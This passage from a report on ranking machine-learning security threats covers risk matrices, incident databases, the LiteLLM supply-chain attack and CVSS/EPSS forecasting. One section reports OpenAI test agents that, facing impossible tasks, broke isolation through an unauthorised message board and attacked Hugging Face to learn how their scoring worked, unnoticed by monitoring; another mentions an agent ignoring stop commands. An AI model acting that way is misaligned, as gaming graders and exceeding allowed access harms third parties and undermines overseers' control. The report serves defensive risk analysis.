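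Changing the numbers assigned to the ratings can also reverse a ranking, even if the ratings stay the same. If Microsoft's low, medium and high impacts were worth 1, 3 and 10, and the likelihoods still 1, 2 and 3, poisoning would outrank evasion, 10 to 9. The ratings alone determine the order of two attacks only if one is rated at least as high on both factors and higher on at least one. For example, inversion, with medium likelihood and high impact, must outrank inference, which is medium on both. This determines the order of 4 of the 10 possible pairs among the matrix's five attacks, while the order of the other 6 depends on the numbers assigned to low, medium and high.

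Huang and colleagues also multiply levels, so they call their total a heuristic summary. They rely mainly on the number of attacks at each feasibility level, which requires no assumption about the distances between levels.

### Cox's critique and the case for coarse scales

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, criticised risk matrices, which are tables that turn a likelihood level and an impact level into a risk level. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also argued that organisations cannot allocate money effectively using the categories alone, and that rating an uncertain harm involves subjective judgement.

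His most serious criticism is that a matrix can do worse than chance when likely events tend to be mild and severe events rare. Suppose likelihood and damage both run from 0 to 1, and a threat is a low risk if both are under 0.5 and a medium risk if one of them is higher. A threat with a likelihood of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 has an expected damage of 0.14 and is rated low. Another with a likelihood of 0.6 and damage of 0.15 has an expected damage of only 0.09 but is rated medium. Among all threats whose likelihood and damage add up to 0.75, as they do in both examples, every medium risk has a lower expected damage than every low one, so a team that followed the matrix would get every comparison between the two groups backwards.

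The most damaging attacks on machine learning tend to need the most access, so attacks with a higher impact may often be less likely. In Microsoft's matrix, extraction has a high likelihood and a low impact, poisoning has a low likelihood and a high impact, and no attack is high on both.

People who defend coarse scales usually want them only for triage, which means separating the threats that need attention now from those that can wait. Assessors rarely have reliable probabilities for attacks, and a figure like 0.37 can make a guess look like a measurement. Huang and colleagues chose four levels partly to avoid "unwarranted numerical precision". Most of the CVSS users in the 2023 survey knew about the scale's problems and still found it useful.

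Better design can also reduce the errors. *Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommended logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one before. If each level of likelihood and cost covers a tenfold range, a team can add the two levels instead of multiplying them. Two threats with the same total may still differ in expected cost by a factor of almost 100. But a threat whose total is at least two levels higher always has the larger expected cost, provided the assessor chose the right levels. Cox's analysis also allows for a matrix in which every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom category. Among other conditions, no cell in the top category can border one in the bottom category.

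The defence is persuasive for triage but weak when scores are close. The shop's team could use coarse levels to see that poisoning and evasion both deserve attention, but not to decide which comes first when the scores are 1.23 and 1.07.

Coarse scales also make assessors appear to agree more. If Huang and colleagues had merged scores of 0 and 1 into "weak" and scores of 2 and 3 into "strong", exact agreement between their two assessors would have risen from 60% to 83%, and unweighted kappa from 0.41 to 0.63. Merging would also have removed the distinction between a weak control and a missing one, which their feasibility rules depend on.

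### Agreement and accuracy

If each control has one correct score, two assessors who score it differently can't both be right, so disagreement limits their average accuracy. Two assessors who agree on 60% of controls can average at most 80% accuracy. They reach 80% only if both are right whenever they agree and one is right whenever they disagree.

Agreement between assessors does not show that a ranking is correct, because they can all make the same mistake. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) describes this problem in automatic scanners that check skills, which are add-ons for language models. Scanners that look for similar things may miss the same threats, so several low-risk verdicts do not establish that a skill is safe. The paper recommends showing users what the scanners found in common separately from what each one added. Human experts who learned about attacks from the same published experiments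 may also miss the same threats.

Averaging scores from more assessors reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If eight people make independent errors of typically 1 point, their average will typically be off by about 0.35 points. If all eight overrate a threat by 1 point because they assume the same unrealistic attacker, their average will still be off by 1 point.

Teams can at least use disagreement to identify which judgements to examine. When a system's owners cannot agree on the impact of an attack, Huang and colleagues recommend recording the lowest and highest plausible levels, reporting results with the highest, and repeating the calculation with the lowest. If the threat's rank changes, the team knows to investigate that impact before spending money based on the ranking. Otherwise, it doesn't need to settle the disagreement.

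## Which threats appear in recorded incidents?

Assessors who learned about attacks from the same published experiments can all make the same mistake, and consulting more such assessors doesn't correct it. Records of past attacks are a separate source of evidence, but an attack enters a record only if someone notices it, discloses it and writes it up. Collectors also count different things, which is why one collection has 32 incidents and another has almost 19,000.

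### What each record counts

One of the most relevant collections is also the smallest, with 32 reports of AI security incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled it for *When Your AI Becomes a Target* from earlier reports and new ones they gathered themselves. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024, later updated) compared nine collections as they stood in June 2025. Only Grosse and colleagues' collection used anonymous reports, while most relied on public material such as research papers and news stories.

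MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contained 33 case studies in September 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025), and 57 by August 2026, according to EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. Some describe attacks by criminals, and others describe attacks that researchers carried out to show that a system was vulnerable. The increase doesn't measure growth in attacks, because MITRE was also working to add content and speed up reporting (MITRE, 2026).

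Since September 2025, ATLAS has labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so a team should check the label before assuming criminals use it. The labels apply only to techniques, so they do not show which of the 57 case studies were attacks and which were demonstrations.

The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near-harms involving AI, including those that involved no attack, such as a pedestrian's death in a collision with a self-driving car. In March 2026 it contained 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). By the end of July, its incident numbering had reached 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

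Of the 148 incidents added from May to July, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, 25 concerned political influence, and only 11 fell under agents and cybersecurity. Not all of those 11 were attacks on AI systems. One was an attack in which someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, Google alleged that criminals had used its Gemini model as a tool to build phishing sites. A third was an accident in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails and ignored commands to stop.

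The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could lead to harm.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets a stricter test for its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which includes a software flaw only if the agency has evidence that attackers have used it. In August 2026 it added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that could let attackers run code without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* reports another 2026 entry, for a flaw in LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models. An entry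 is strong evidence that an attack took place, but it doesn't give the number of attacks or victims.

The data behind OWASP's 2026 list are weaker evidence of attacks than the number of incidents suggests. According to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), 6,297 of the 6,639 classified incidents (95%) came from public vulnerability databases. These entries are mostly notices about flaws and their patches, and a developer may have fixed a flaw before any attacker found it. The other 342 incidents came from a database of AI harms and controversies, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

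| Record | Latest total | Does every entry show an attack on an AI system in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 incidents (2024) | Largely, since these are security incidents |
| MITRE ATLAS | 57 case studies (August 2026) | No, some are researchers' demonstrations |
| AI Incident Database | Numbered up to 1618 (July 2026) | No, most are misuse of AI or accidents |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | No, it covers harms of all kinds and events that could lead to harm |
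| OWASP's incident data | 7,714 incidents (2026) | No, most are notices of software flaws |
| CISA's catalogue | At least two flaws in AI tools added in 2026 | Yes, but without the number of attacks |

### Ordinary security failures and the stages attackers target

Grosse and colleagues analysed the attackers' targets and goals, the causes of the incidents and possible mitigations. They found that many incidents happened because organisations had not followed established security and privacy practices. They suggest that access control may help against attacks aimed directly at AI, though they found little research on best practices. Bieringer and colleagues cite the same collection of incidents as evidence that ordinary security incidents are still more common than attacks on the AI itself.

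This supports the shop's plan to repair its web server. To reach the training data, the attacker first exploits a flaw that any online business might have, and the shop can fix it without knowing anything about machine learning.

With only 32 incidents, however, a threat's absence means little. Even if they were a random sample, an attack that never appeared among them could still account for up to about 9% of all incidents, at 95% confidence, because

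(1 − 0.09)³² ≈ 0.05

The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is greater. Grosse and colleagues also warn that published accounts often omit crucial details about the company and its AI application. Without these details, they could not investigate the attackers' motives thoroughly, and it is often unclear how the victim could have prevented the incident.

Two larger studies assign attacks to lifecycle stages. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examines 89 attack scenarios, although the counts it lists by source add up to 88: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from research papers. A December 2025 study by Foundjem and colleagues, which shares two authors with the earlier one, examines 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers.

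Both studies conclude that attackers most often target data collection, training, testing and inference (the use of the finished model). These four stages cover most of the lifecycle, so the finding barely helps a team choose among them. But Foundjem and colleagues add that the dominant techniques disproportionately target pretraining and inference.

The later study also relies less on the experience of victims. Research papers supplied 59% of its threats, compared with about 15% of the scenarios in 2022, so its results depend more on what researchers choose to study. Foundjem and colleagues used a language model to extract techniques, vulnerabilities and lifecycle stages from more than 300 articles. Their paper wrongly gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network, a type of model used mainly for images. This mistake is a reason to check a sample of the extracted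 lifecycle stages, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Krawczyk and colleagues cite another breakdown, of 500 attacks in a dataset named after ATLAS: 53.6% exploited weaknesses in models, 35.2% weaknesses in data and 11.2% weaknesses in deployment. ATLAS had only 33 case studies in September 2025, so most of the 500 must come from elsewhere. The percentages may not match the stages at which the attacks took place, since evasion, for example, exploits a weakness in the model but happens in deployment.

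### LiteLLM: an attack that began with a security scanner

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Developers use LiteLLM to send requests to language models from many companies. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) puts its downloads at roughly 3 million a day.

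The attack began with one of LiteLLM's own controls, a tool called Trivy that its developers used to scan their software for security problems during the automatic build. According to Datadog Security Labs, attackers had already compromised Trivy in a campaign that also reached other software companies and projects. The compromised scanner exposed a token, a digital key that let the attackers publish under LiteLLM's name (PyPI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

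On March 24, attackers released two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and other credentials from machines that installed them. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports an analysis that found 46,996 downloads of these versions in 46 minutes. LiteLLM normally has about 3 million downloads a day, or 96,000 in 46 minutes, so perhaps half of the people and programs that downloaded it in that time got a malicious version. The number of victims is unknown, because one automated system can download the same package many times.

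The same analysis found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM. About 88% of them lacked the simple protection of pinning LiteLLM to a chosen version, which prevents new releases from being installed automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that customers who ran its official Docker image, which bundles the program with the software it needs, were not affected because the image used pinned versions.

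No security control seems to have detected the malware. Trend Micro reports that a bug made the malware keep starting new processes until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was the first to report it to PyPI. PyPI then quarantined the two versions, which stopped new downloads.

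LiteLLM's developers estimate that the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for British health organisations, gives start and end times almost three hours apart. If the alert is right, the count of 46,996 downloads omits more than two hours. LiteLLM later reported no signs of tampering in its last 20 versions. The attackers had meanwhile moved on to Telnyx, a package for telephone services, on March 27.

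The malware stole credentials and did not need to alter any model or training data, but stolen credentials can give an attacker access to both. If a similar package on the shop's training server stole a password that allowed changes to the feature store, the thief would have the same access as an employee who can write to the store. Poisoning would then become a much more urgent threat.

Trivy's role also shows why teams should be careful about crediting controls with reducing risk. A scanner can reduce the risk from known flaws but also create a new route for attackers if it has access to important credentials. A team should include that route in its attack graph even if the scanner works well.

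### OpenAI: test agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

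Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve, and agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The mistake in the evaluation's design therefore led to harm at another company before one of the models involved had been released to the public.

Isolation failed because the agents shared an internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart. An assessor might have counted each agent's sandbox as a separate control, but the shared service weakened them all. The beta-factor model is meant to measure this kind of common cause.

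Monitoring failed too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's systems did not alert the staff running the test. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents start using the message board |
| 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
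| 12 | Many agents' runs end, and the attack winds down |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face about any effect on its data |
| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

METR does not know why so many runs ended on July 12, so its account contains no evidence that a control stopped the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier signals could have led to a faster response. It also said the agents did not have the same type of safeguards as its public products. A team assessing a threat during evaluation should therefore count only the controls running at that stage, even if stronger ones will be in place after release.

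OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and strengthened the isolation of models under test, including from the internet.

METR's figures cover only part of the affair, because its investigation focused on July 7 to 13 and excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the analysis relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The data was also missing a small part of the activity.

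### Why some attacks are missing

The number of incidents in a record depends on more than the number of attacks:

recorded incidents = attacks × share noticed × share disclosed × share collected

Suppose evasion and poisoning each succeed 100 times. Victims notice 40% of the evasions and 4% of the poisonings, and they disclose a quarter of those they notice. If collectors find 80% of the disclosures, the record will contain about 8 evasions and 1 poisoning, even though both attacks succeeded equally often. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a real record. If it contains eight times as many evasions as poisonings, a team should ask whether a poisoning could be one-eighth as likely to be recorded.

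Poisoning is probably much harder to notice. In laboratory tests, some backdoors almost never appeared without their trigger. Bieringer and colleagues point out that even when a model visibly misbehaves, the cause may be polluted or low-quality data, reused model weights or faulty code, and it may be impossible to prove which. A malicious record in the training data does not prove the cause either, because the model may not have learned the attack from it. At the shop, staff could easily mistake the effects of poisoning for drift and retrain the classifier without reporting an incident.

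Victims also have reason not to report an attack, because a full account may reveal details of a model or dataset that the company wants to keep secret. Bieringer and colleagues add that teams often assume security is another team's responsibility, so it may be unclear who should report an incident. Krawczyk and colleagues also warn that many attacks go unreported.

Both attacks described above affected outsiders. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were in a public repository, and Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible. A company that discovered tampering in a private training set might have no outside victim to make the matter public.

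Incident records can overrepresent visible misuse. A deepfake of a politician is public from the start, so journalists can report it without access to anyone's computers. Atherton warns that clusters in the AI Incident Database partly reflect what its editors researched. The batch from May to July includes more than a dozen cases of manipulated media about Kosovo because he looked closely at local news there and worked backward. Several incidents involving agents from late July missed the cutoff and will appear in the next batch.

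The number of reports is an even poorer guide than the number of incidents, because it gives extra weight to the incidents that attracted the most coverage. The database had about four reports per incident in March 2026.

Missing labels make it hard to correct for these biases. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for the attacker's intent, the type of failure and the lifecycle phase, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently. A search for poisoning during training could therefore miss relevant cases. AVID, another public database, assigns lifecycle stages, but Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in it. One of the reports concerns bias rather than an attack, in a model that judged the same neutral sentence differently depending on the country it mentioned.

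A well-documented attack is good evidence that a threat is real, but a lack of recorded attacks is much weaker evidence that a threat is rare, especially for poisoning.

### A proposal for better reports

Bieringer and colleagues argue that neither AI harm reports nor conventional security reports suit attacks on AI. Harm reports usually describe who suffered and how badly, but not the attacker. The draft standards for them build on an OECD format with 29 fields, none of which covers the attacker or their ability to exploit weaknesses. Conventional security reporting is designed for flaws in particular programs, which a developer can usually fix. But nearly every model has potential weaknesses, such as vulnerability to evasion, that may have no complete fix.

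They therefore propose that reports concentrate on which weaknesses attackers actually exploit. Each report would ideally trace the attacker's steps and identify the root cause. If someone steals a model, for instance, the report would record whether the attacker copied the file after a break-in or extracted the model through queries. The damage is similar, but copying calls for better protection of the file, while extraction calls for limits on queries.

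A report would also give the model's exact version and lifecycle stage, the origin of its data and components, its intended and actual use, and the defences in place. These details would help other organisations judge whether the same attack could work on their systems. In the LiteLLM case, they would include the scanner's access to the publishing token and whether each user had pinned the package.

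To protect trade secrets, an organisation could demonstrate the root cause of an incident on a different model. For example, if a certain string made a private language model repeat its training data, researchers could test whether it does the same to a public model. This works only if the organisation has identified the cause correctly, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be difficult or impossible.

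In ordinary software security, researchers usually give a developer time to fix a flaw before they publish it. But many weaknesses in AI have no quick fix, so Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches. Developers would have time to restrict access or add other defences before publication, and could then use each batch to strengthen the next versions of their models.

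An independent body would receive the reports, check the claims and control access to the data. It could withhold sensitive information or publish it only as totals, and regular audits would help it earn trust. Bieringer and colleagues prefer this to a national agency, partly because of uncertainty over US government funding for MITRE's vulnerability programme in 2025. They also consider insurers, which would have a legitimate interest in the data, but think a fully independent body would be more suitable.

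The main difficulty is making reports both detailed and easy to file. An attack on AI can consist of a single query, so there may be far more incidents than people could document by hand. Bieringer and colleagues suggest reusing documents that developers already write, such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and training. They also suggest making reports machine-readable so that software can check them. These changes would reduce the work, but they would not give a company a reason to report an embarrassing attack or help it notice a hidden one.

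Even with good reports, the independent body could calculate a threat's likelihood only if it also knew how many similar systems were in use, including those that nobody had attacked. If five systems were poisoned in a year, the rate would be 10% among 50 similar systems but 0.1% among 5,000.

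## Have the rankings predicted incidents?

To test a ranking's predictive validity, or how well it matches what later happens, a researcher records the ranking and compares it with the incidents that follow. One search found no study that did this for machine learning threats. The search covered only arXiv preprints from January 2025 on, so it could have missed an older paper, a journal article or a company's internal review.

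Huang and colleagues state that their framework "does not predict incident rates". Their feasibility levels leave out how often attackers try a technique, what they would gain and how they would adapt. A technique at the highest feasibility level could therefore cause no incidents for years without showing that the level was wrong.

### What researchers have compared the scores with

The closest result in the search was the December 2025 study by Foundjem and colleagues. They trained a graph neural network, a model that learns from links between items, on a network of 57,812 items that included software flaws, affected products and attack techniques. It learned to predict a risk score calculated from a flaw's CVSS ratings (version 2):

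risk score = 0.5 × base score + 0.3 × exploitability + 0.2 × impact

A flaw with a base score of 7.5, an exploitability of 8.6 and an impact of 6.4 gets 3.75 + 2.58 + 1.28 = 7.61.

They then compared the network's predictions with the CVSS base scores of 651 flaws and found a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But the base score makes up half of the formula, and CVSS calculates that score from the formula's other two parts. The correlation therefore measures how well the network reproduces CVSS, not whether attackers later used the flaws.

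A second comparison found a correlation of 0.58 between the score and the costs of 87 cases in the AI Incident Database. Cost is a better check because it comes from outside CVSS. The comparison shows whether the score can sort past incidents by cost, but it doesn't test whether the score can predict which threats will cause incidents, because all 87 had already happened.

Foundjem and colleagues also tried the score with 16 security analysts for two weeks. Across 412 incidents, the average time before an analyst first acted fell from 37 to 28 minutes. The faster response is a practical benefit, but it doesn't show that the score predicted incidents.

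Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored attacks on language models but did not check the scores against incidents. They judged each scoring system by how much its scores varied, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They found that most of the damage scores in DREAD were 7, 8 or 9 out of 10, and concluded that four of DREAD's five factors were unsuitable for ranking these attacks.

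A useful ranking needs scores that vary, but widely varying scores may still be wrong. If a third of attacks scored 7, a third 8 and a third 9, the coefficient of variation would be about 10%. Random whole numbers from 1 to 10 would have a coefficient of about 52%, even though they wouldn't predict incidents.

### Checking Microsoft's matrix against past cases

Without a proper test, one can at least compare a published ranking with the existing record. Microsoft's starter matrix is a convenient choice because it rates the likelihood of five types of attack. Foundjem and colleagues list the 26 case studies that MITRE ATLAS held when they collected their data, and 14 of the titles clearly point to one of the five types:

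| Attack | Likelihood in Microsoft's matrix | ATLAS case studies, sorted by title |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | High | 8 |
| Extraction | High | 1 |
| Inference | Medium | 0 |
| Inversion | Medium | 0 |
| Poisoning | Low | 5 |

The matrix is right about evasion but seems wrong about poisoning, which has the lowest likelihood rating and the second-highest incident count. The ratings rank one attack above the other in eight pairs, and the incident counts match that order in five. All three mismatches involve poisoning. Ratings assigned at random would match 3.6 of the eight pairs on average, so the matrix does only slightly better than chance.

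A perfect match would not have been strong evidence either. Two highs, two mediums and one low can be distributed among five attacks in

5! / (2! × 2! × 1!) = 30

ways. If the incident record put the five attacks in a strict order, with no ties, exactly one of the 30 would fit, so a random assignment would fit 1 time in 30. Anyone who checked ten unrelated matrices of this kind would have a 29% chance of finding at least one that fitted by luck.

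The mismatch is weak evidence against the matrix, too. The case studies include demonstrations, such as one where researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks got past a detector for botnet traffic. Sorting the cases by title also hides attacks with several steps. For example, Foundjem and colleagues list the target model in ProofPoint Evasion as a copycat, which suggests that extraction came first. The zeros for inference and inversion may mean only that victims rarely notice these attacks.

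One of the poisoning cases also predates the matrix. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in 2016, so it would not count as a successful prediction even if Microsoft had rated poisoning as highly likely.

The other 12 titles include prompt injection and a compromised software package, neither of which has a row in the matrix, so its ranking couldn't have predicted them. The matrix also doesn't specify a period, a kind of system or whether "likelihood" refers to attempts or successes, so no particular number of incidents could prove it wrong. Microsoft calls it a "basic" matrix for getting started, and it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast.

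### Severity scores and exploited software flaws

Better evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have compared scores for thousands of flaws with records of attacks. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) examined whether the flaws with high CVSS scores were the ones attackers exploited. The figures below come from an earlier version, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), and differ slightly from those in the published article.

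They took 49,599 flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and compared them with 1,277 that the security company Symantec had found in viruses and network attacks. Dividing the number of exploited flaws in each band by the total shows how much a high score meant:

| CVSS score | All flaws | Exploited flaws | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| From 6 to below 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
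| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

A flaw in the top band was about seven times as likely to have been exploited as one in the bottom band, so the scores had some predictive value. But more than 91% of the flaws in the top band did not appear in Symantec's data, and more than half of the exploited flaws were outside the top band. Fixing every flaw that scored 6 or more would have covered 79% of the exploited flaws, but it would have required fixes for 27,884 flaws, of which only about 1,000 were exploited.

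Some of the difference between bands could come from other characteristics, such as the age of a flaw or the type of software. Allodi and Massacci therefore used a case-control study, which compared exploited flaws with randomly chosen flaws that had similar characteristics. Choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone reduced the risk by only about 3%. Also considering whether someone had published a working exploit, or sold one on the black market, raised the reduction to as much as 60%.

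A flaw's presence on the black market was the strongest sign that attackers would use it, ahead of how much damage it could do. About 76% of the flaws in exploit kits, which are packages of attack tools sold to criminals, also appeared in Symantec's data.

Case-control studies use past events, so this one did not test a forecast. Symantec's data also left out direct attacks by individual hackers on particular companies, and those attacks may involve different flaws.

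### A system that makes dated forecasts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, publishes new scores every day. The model learns from past exploitation, using information such as the flaw's age, vendor, description, CVSS ratings, online mentions and published exploit code.

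Developers of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can test it by taking its scores from one day and recording which vulnerabilities attackers exploit over the next month. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested version 3 this way, using scores from December 1, 2022. *EPSS*, an article from Empirical Security, which helps develop the system, used scores from February 1, 2025 to test version 4.

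Three measures describe the results. Effort is the share of all flaws that a strategy tells a company to fix, efficiency is the share of those that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the strategy includes. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two strategies with roughly equal coverage:

| Strategy | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
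| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | 47% | About the same |

The second strategy covers about as many exploited flaws with less than an eighth of the effort.

Version 5, the current one, came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that this version scores more than 318,000 flaws. The developers improved the program that recognises exploit code, the method for ranking flaws and the calibration of the probabilities. In a well-calibrated system, attackers exploit about 10% of the flaws with a score of 0.1.

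On data from May 4, 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on a measure that is higher when a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. The score of 0.633 does not mean that version 5 finds 63.3% of exploited flaws, and it can't be compared with results from other years because both the flaws and the exploitation data have changed.

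These figures come from the system's developers, and outsiders can't fully reproduce them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model. *FORGE* (2026) also cites two studies in which scores were often low or missing when serious flaws entered CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

### An outside test with a fixed budget

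In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested version 4 against entries in CISA's catalogue. They reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after its publication in the NVD, then selected 5% of the flaws using CVSS and, separately, 5% using EPSS. They counted how many in each selection were added to the catalogue in the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Entered the catalogue | Selected by EPSS | Selected by CVSS | Expected from a random 5% |
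|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.55 |

EPSS did much better in 2025, but neither system was clearly better in early 2026. In each period, more than half of the flaws that entered the catalogue were missing from both selections.

The CVSS results depended heavily on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. In early 2026, 169 flaws scored above 9.8 and another 1,434 scored exactly 9.8, but only 589 places were left for them. The researchers selected the ones published first, which gave CVSS 4 correct selections. Other choices among the tied flaws would have given it between 1 and 5. For 2025, CVSS could have made at most 9 correct selections however the ties were broken, compared with 16 for EPSS. Rankings of machine learning threats have the same problem, since they often use only three or four levels.

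CISA's catalogue also omits many exploited flaws and may list others long after attacks begin. EPSS forecasts exploitation within 30 days, so the test measures how useful it is for a related purpose, predicting catalogue entries.

*ThreatLens* (2026) describes a model trained to predict catalogue entries directly. In a test on later data, one version placed 97.8% of the flaws in its weekly top 50 at least once before they entered the catalogue, compared with 27.2% for EPSS and 25.0% for CVSS. A forecast can therefore do much better when its developers train it to predict the outcome its users care about.

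### What machine learning threats lack

EPSS can be tested because it makes forecasts for many separate flaws, each with a standard identification number, and attackers exploit some of them every month. Empirical Security collects evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws a month. Exploitation is also clear enough to record automatically, and archived daily scores show what EPSS forecast before each attack.

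Most machine learning threats meet none of these conditions. A scheme may rank five families of attack, or a few dozen techniques, but the most relevant collection has only 32 incidents. "Poisoning" covers both a false label in a shop's feature store and a hidden trigger in a language model, and an organisation may never discover either. Few organisations publish their rankings, so outsiders can't check how threats were ranked before an incident.

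Flaws in the software around a model are an exception. The LiteLLM and Langflow flaws in CISA's catalogue have identification numbers, so EPSS can score them. If the flaw in the shop's web server is in a widely used program, the team could look up its score. But the score would be the probability that someone exploits the flaw anywhere in the next 30 days, not the probability of an attack on the shop, so the team couldn't directly substitute it for the 0.71 or 0.61 in the attack graph. The next step, in which the classifier learns from the false labels, has no EPSS score.

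### When a correct warning looks wrong

Even with plenty of data, a ranking can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose that, without any new controls, 40 of 1,000 similar shops would suffer poisoning in a year and 20 would suffer evasion. A ranking correctly puts poisoning first, and every shop adds a label check that stops 70% of poisoning cases. That year, 12 shops suffer poisoning and 20 suffer evasion. Anyone who compared the ranking with these totals would conclude that it had the order backwards.

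A ranking can also look more accurate than it is because it affects which threats people monitor. If the shops monitor their data more closely because poisoning ranks first, they may notice half of all poisoning cases instead of a tenth. With 30 actual cases either way, the number recorded would rise from 3 to 15.

EPSS largely avoids the first problem because it forecasts exploitation anywhere in the world. When one company fixes a flaw, attackers can still use it against others. A ranking for a single organisation does have this problem, because the team that reads the forecast also controls much of the outcome.

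Researchers can reduce the problem by recording when each control started working. They can then compare the incidents with a ranking that includes the controls in place at the time, instead of one from before the team acted. Counting blocked attempts would also help. If the label check rejects 28 batches of false labels, the rejections are evidence that the warning was right, though someone would still have to separate attacks from ordinary mistakes.

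The most reliable approach would be to randomise when organisations add a control. Suppose 200 organisations plan to add the same control but can't all do so at once. If a draw decides which 100 go first, the difference in incidents between the two groups while the other 100 wait shows how many the control prevents. Every organisation would eventually get the control, but delaying it would be hard to justify for a severe threat.

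### Do propagation and control credit help?

A ranking that predicts incidents well might do so because of its basic likelihood and impact ratings. To find out whether propagation or credit for controls adds anything, researchers would have to calculate the ranking with and without each one. For the shop, the four versions are:

| What the score includes | Poisoning | Evasion | First |
|---|---|---|---|
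| Neither | 1.36 | 2.13 | Evasion |
| Propagation to the other two models | 4.09 | 2.13 | Poisoning |
| Credit for the label check and query limit | 0.41 | 1.07 | Evasion |
| Both | 1.23 | 1.07 | Poisoning |

In the shop's ranking, propagation determines which threat comes first, and controls change only the size of the gap between threats. The shop could therefore help test whether accounting for propagation improves the choice of top threat, but not whether crediting controls does. To test that, researchers would need other organisations where crediting controls changes the order.

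The two additions also need to be tested against different outcomes. Credit for controls mainly lowers the estimated likelihood of an attack, so a count of successful attacks can show whether it improves the ranking. In the shop's scores, propagation raises the impact of a break-in but not its likelihood, so including it could make a ranking worse at predicting the number of incidents and better at predicting losses. A fair test would record how many models each incident affected and what it cost.

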